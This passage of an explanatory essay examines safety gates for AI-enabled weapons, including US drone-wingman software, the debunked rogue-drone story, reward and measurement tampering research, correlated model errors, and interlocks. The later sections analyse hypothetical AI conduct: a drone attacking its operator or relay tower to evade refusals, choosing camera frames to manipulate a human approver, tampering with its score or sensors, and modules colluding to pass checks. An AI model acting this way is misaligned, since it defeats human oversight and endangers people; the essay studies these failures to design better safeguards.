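*CAMUS* offers a partial solution, using a simulator to supply the missing definition. The simulator *g* turns a scene's settings *s*, including where the pedestrians are, into an image, and the network *f* responds to that image. Engineers can then try to prove that the response *f*(*g*(*s*)) is safe for every possible *s*, including scenes nobody has tested. The method worked on a toy driving example, but the proof covers only pedestrians as the simulator draws them. A simulator could likewise define an enemy truck by its shape and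 markings, but the proof would still not cover a farmer who had bought an old army truck.

Run-time assurance can still make a weapon safer by checking things that sensors measure well. A monitor could block any shot outside a permitted area, after a set time or within 500 metres of a friendly radio beacon. It would not protect a farmer inside the permitted area, so identifying the target still requires a person or another source of evidence.

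### The drone wingmen: modules for competition and upgrades

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. Their software is modular, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with checking targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) describes two layers. *Flight autonomy* handles basic flying. *Mission autonomy*, the "AI pilot", turns an operator's general instructions into specific manoeuvres and directs the flight software.

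A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how the mission software connects to the aircraft, so the Air Force can buy the two from different companies. In one flight, a drone built by the defence company Anduril switched from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's own. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* gives four reasons for the standard: faster updates, more competition, lower costs and software that can move between aircraft in hours. It does not list an independent check before firing as an aim.

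Keeping the autopilot separate from the mission software does have safety benefits for flying. In April 2026 a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, and investigators found that its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the autopilot and resumed flights after about six weeks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that the separation also lets developers update the mission software often without endangering basic airworthiness.

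But if the mission software labels a friendly jet hostile, flight software that works perfectly would fly the drone into a good position to shoot the jet down. Replacing one company's mission software with another's might remove that error or introduce a new one. Either way, nothing at the boundary between the two layers would check the label.

In June 2026 the Air Force cleared the YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A for production and awarded contracts for both the aircraft and the mission software (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). The YFQ-44A fired its first live missile in July. An F-22 crew has since controlled a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*).

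The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to fire a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same release, General Dale White says the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters", but the release doesn't define those parameters. The two statements are compatible if the pilot chooses one aircraft to attack and the parameters cover matters such as range and timing. If the parameters described an area and a type of target, the drone would be choosing its own targets, and US policy would class it as autonomous.

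The July test followed the first pattern. An Anduril executive quoted in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) said that the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage it, and the drone fired. The operator's instruction was therefore the gate. As in November, the target existed only as data, so these shots tested the launch and the connections between operator, drone and missile, but not whether an operator would notice that a track belonged to a friendly aircraft.

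An F-22 pilot whose own radar shows the target has some evidence that did not come from the drone. An operator beyond line of sight who sees only the track has no independent evidence, like the turret operator who sees only the labelled video, so the software would warrant an equally cautious control category.

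## The rogue-drone story: an AI with a reason to defeat its gate

In the cases so far, gates failed because a person or machine made a mistake or because there was too little time. An AI might also learn to get around its gate because doing so earns it a higher score. The best-known illustration is an untrue story about a drone that killed its operator.

### What Hamilton said

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a conference in London in May 2023. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports that he described a simulated test in which an AI drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites and an operator gave the final "go/no go". The drone had been trained to treat destroying the sites as the preferred result, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. The trainers then deducted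 points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

The story went viral after the conference host published a summary. Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that on 2 June the Air Force said it had run no such test and called the story a "hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton said he had misspoken, but still considered it "a plausible outcome". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) adds that the thought experiment came from outside the military, though Full Fact could not establish where.

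The story is therefore no evidence of how any AI behaves. It is an argument, and it has to be judged by its premises.

### The premises

Suppose a drone earns one point for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator refuses four because there are people nearby. The drone scores six points with the gate and would score ten without it. That difference gives it a reason to attack the gate only if:

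1. its score counts destroyed sites and ignores refusals;
2. it can do something that stops the refusals from reaching it;
3. it can still fire afterwards;
4. it plans far enough ahead to connect the loss of the tower with later points, or its training rewarded drones that happened to hit the tower.

The third premise is that the operator was on the loop, meaning the drone could fire unless someone stopped it. Hamilton spoke of a "go/no go" decision, but if every shot had required a "go", destroying the tower would have cut the drone's score from six to zero.

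*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a general form of the argument. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding some results more than others. By the paper's definition, such an AI has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can do so and the event increases its reward. The paper leaves open whether the AI would need to understand the connection, so the fourth premise allows for a drone that learned by accident.

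The trainers in the story tried a penalty. Attacking the gate still raises the AI's score when *q* × *r* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that the attack works, *r* is the number of sites the operator would refuse and *c* is the penalty in points. A five-point penalty is enough for a mission with four refusals, even if the attack is certain to work, but not for a longer mission with 40. A penalty also covers only the acts its designers thought of, and the trainers had not thought of the tower.

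Designers can do better by changing what earns points or what the gun needs in order to fire:

| Design | Score if the tower stands | Score if the drone destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| One point per site destroyed | 6 | 10 |
| The same, with five points off for destroying the tower | 6 | 5 |
| One point per site destroyed with approval | 6 | 0 |
| One point per site destroyed and one per refusal obeyed | 10 | 10 |
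| One point per site destroyed, but the gun can't fire without a "go" | 6 | 0 |

Rewarding the drone for obeying refusals works only if an obeyed refusal earns exactly as many points as a strike. If it earns 0.9 points, the drone scores 9.6 with the tower and 10 without it, so it again has a reason to attack the tower. If it earns 1.1, the drone can gain by proposing bad targets for the operator to refuse. Awarding points only for approved sites gives the drone a reason to protect the tower, but also to obtain more approvals.

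The story assumes that the drone plans ahead. That assumption is easy to weaken in a drone that only steers towards a target a pilot has marked, because nothing that happens after the impact affects its score. It is harder to remove from a drone that has to manage a whole mission. Training the drone in a simulator where nothing can damage the tower would also prevent it from learning to attack the tower by accident.

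In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions the premise about reward, arguing that reinforcement learning systems do not seek rewards and need not produce agents with goals of their own. A drone in combat may receive no points, because training has already fixed its behaviour. Its behaviour towards the gate then depends on whether attacking the gate ever earned points during training. Everitt and colleagues mainly model systems that keep learning while in use. They expect many of their results to hold for systems trained beforehand, but leave the details for later work.

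### Tampering with the score or the picture

An AI might also interfere with the process that produces its score. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, and special squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. An ordinary learning agent that plays optimally sets both rewards to plus one and collects everything.

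One remedy is an agent that judges all its future plans by its current scoring rule, so that it would gain nothing from a more generous rule later. However, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks if it considers how a correction would change its later behaviour, whereas it accepts the correction and collects diamonds if it ignores this effect. By analogy, a drone that considered the effect might avoid contact with an operator who was about to change its orders.

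Neither version would fix Hamilton's drone, because its designers had counted the wrong thing. The drone had not tampered with its score, which correctly counted the sites it destroyed. Everitt and colleagues say that their methods leave open the problem of choosing a good reward.

In another version of the game, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, and the scoring program counts them as real. But the pictures also obstruct the view the agent needs to find its way. If the agent and the scoring program use different observations, the agent can falsify the program's view without obstructing its own, so it has a stronger incentive to do so.

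Something similar could happen to a human approver. In a unified design with a human approval step added, the AI that controls the sensors may also choose what the approver sees, while it aims with the full data. Suppose the drone that earns points only for approved sites shows the operator one of five camera frames from each of the ten sites. At the four doubtful sites, a bus full of people is visible in four of the five frames. If the drone chose frames at random, the operator would miss the bus at a doubtful site 20% of the time and approve 6.8 of the ten sites on average. Training that rewards approvals would favour the frame without the bus, until the operator approved all ten.

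This route needs much less planning than attacking a tower, because the reward follows the next decision. It would also be harder to notice, because the records would show a person approving every shot. Advice optimised for results favours manipulating the client's decision, so Drexler proposes optimising it for results *given* what the client does, which need not favour manipulation. In the drone's case, designers could score the software on how accurately it predicted who would be hit if the operator approved the shot, and not reward it for the approval itself.

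More sensors help only if the AI can't influence all of them. *Measurement tampering* means subverting several measurements so that they all indicate success when the task has failed. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests ways of detecting it using short programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's contents for a diamond's shine, its hardness and the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the shine and word checks so that they always pass, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

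In the part of the training data where tampering could occur, 40% of cases had three positive measurements and a real diamond, and 10% had three positive measurements but no diamond. Anyone who trusted three positive measurements would have been wrong one time in five. The researchers tried to find the false cases using what a language model had already learned about how the programs work. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

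Roger and colleagues built the tampering cases by hand, so their experiment tests detection and does not show how often an AI would learn to tamper. Everitt and colleagues wrote that the learning agents of their time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering and that the problem would probably grow as agents improved. That lack of capability is less reassuring now that AI coding agents can write a complete missile-launch program from a written specification, as a 2026 experiment on shared errors showed.

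### Drexler's case for limited roles

Drexler more broadly proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks instead of as one agent with a broad goal. A weapon built this way might have one AI that labels vehicles, another that searches for errors in the labels and a third that steers the missile once a person has approved a target. If the labelling AI earns a point for each correct label, an operator who refuses four targets does not lower its score, so it has no incentive to remove the operator.

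Drexler argues that a very capable system need not have broad goals. Designers can also limit what it can do by restricting the information and resources that cross its boundaries. Such restrictions would remove the second premise as well as the first, because an AI that only outputs labels cannot fire a missile at a tower. Separate services can also compete and check each other. But Drexler writes that these advantages "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling very general AI, and that further study is needed on how to stop a group of services from behaving like a single agent.

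Joint training can help a self-driving car detect a half-hidden child, but it can also undo the separation between modules. If a weapon's modules were trained together and scored on the number of targets destroyed, the labelling module would again improve its score by labelling more things hostile.

### Separate programs, similar mistakes

Modules with harmless goals can still make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson reported the classic test of this in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They all worked from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all of them ran on the same million simulated sets of radar echoes.

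Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The errors came from hard parts of the problem. For example, three radar echoes lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundant programs might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that redundancy was useless.

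Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification but used AI programmers. They used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, when 115 such failures were expected. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

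Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times. Voting also removed most of the damage from rare bad programs, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 other programming problems. There, voting among five AI-written programs achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% of it when one model wrote the whole group.

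Results for AI models that judge claims directly are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas randomly chosen wrong answers would match one third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so the errors of better models will not necessarily be more independent.

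Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged, among other tasks, whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*]

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

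Buying the second module from another company may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their separate error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one module wrongly accepts 10% of harmless vehicles as hostile and another 5%. Independent modules would both be wrong about 0.5% of harmless vehicles. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the models' internal numbers. In this example, that would cut the joint error from 2.9% to 2.2%. In their own tests the benefit was small and inconsistent, and with another way of reading the models the joint error rose slightly.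 A more accurate second module would usually be a better purchase than an equally good one from a different maker.

They also propose a check that doesn't require testers to know the correct answers. Testers ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "this truck is military" and "this truck is not military". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so a model trained to avoid contradictions could pass and still mislabel the truck.

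None of these experiments used target-recognition networks, and the amount of shared error varies by task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 17 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics test, while at least one model in a larger group answered each of 130 science questions correctly. Developers would have to measure the overlap for their own weapon, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible amount of testing can establish independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires.

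### Could the modules cooperate?

AI modules can make the same mistakes without sharing a goal, but they might also learn to help each other past a check. Suppose the labelling module earns a point for each target destroyed, and the checking module earns a point for each bad label it catches but loses nothing for those it misses. If the two train together, the labeller could learn to submit five absurd targets along with ten doubtful ones. The checker would reject the five, earn five points and pass the ten. Both modules would score well, and the checker would appear to the operator to be working.

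Drexler thinks designers can prevent such arrangements. He argues that collusion becomes harder as participants become more adversarial and differ more in their knowledge, abilities, situations and roles, and that adding participants can make it harder still. The argument is more persuasive for a large and varied group than for a weapon with one labeller and one checker. It is weakest if both are copies of the same model, because they would have the same training and might respond to the same cues. Critics of the proposal expect very capable systems to find ways of cooperating that their designers did not foresee.

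Engineers can train the labeller and checker separately, restrict their messages to a fixed format and deduct points from the checker for every bad label it misses. They can also include vehicles whose identity they already know, so that the checker's score depends partly on cases the labeller did not choose. These precautions make a learned arrangement between the two modules less likely, but they do not address errors that both would make without one.

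### What a simple interlock adds

An interlock with no AI in it has no score to improve and does not learn from the modules it guards. If a separate circuit in Hamilton's imaginary drone kept each missile from firing until the circuit received a coded "go" for that shot, the drone's AI might still label the sites wrongly and try to strike all ten, but destroying the tower would leave it with no points. The interlock would remove the third premise, and nobody would need to find out what the AI had learned.

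This works only if the AI can't produce the code. As with the gun turret's consent switch, the signal must not pass through the main computer in a form it could imitate or replay. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting a reward process would stop an increasingly capable AI indefinitely. A firing circuit is easier to isolate because it only has to recognise a code, whereas a reward process has to judge whether the AI has done its task. But people install and maintain the circuit, and one of them could connect it wrongly.

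The interlock would not stop the drone from hiding the bus from the operator, who would then send a genuine "go". The operator needs a picture that the drone's AI neither takes nor selects, perhaps from another aircraft. Jamming could block a live "go", so designers might let one approval stay valid for a few minutes within a small area. A simple device can enforce those limits, as in run-time assurance.

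Simple devices can also act on disagreement between complex ones. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that are controlled by two separate programs and turn red if the programs give different results. A drone looking for trucks could likewise hold fire when its two classifiers disagree. Neither safeguard would work if both programs, or both classifiers, made the same mistake.

Small attack drones pose a further difficulty because the drone itself is the ammunition. An interlock on the warhead would stop it from exploding without approval, but the drone could still fly into the operator's antenna and break it. Preventing that would require a separate device that cuts the motors when the drone heads towards its own crew.
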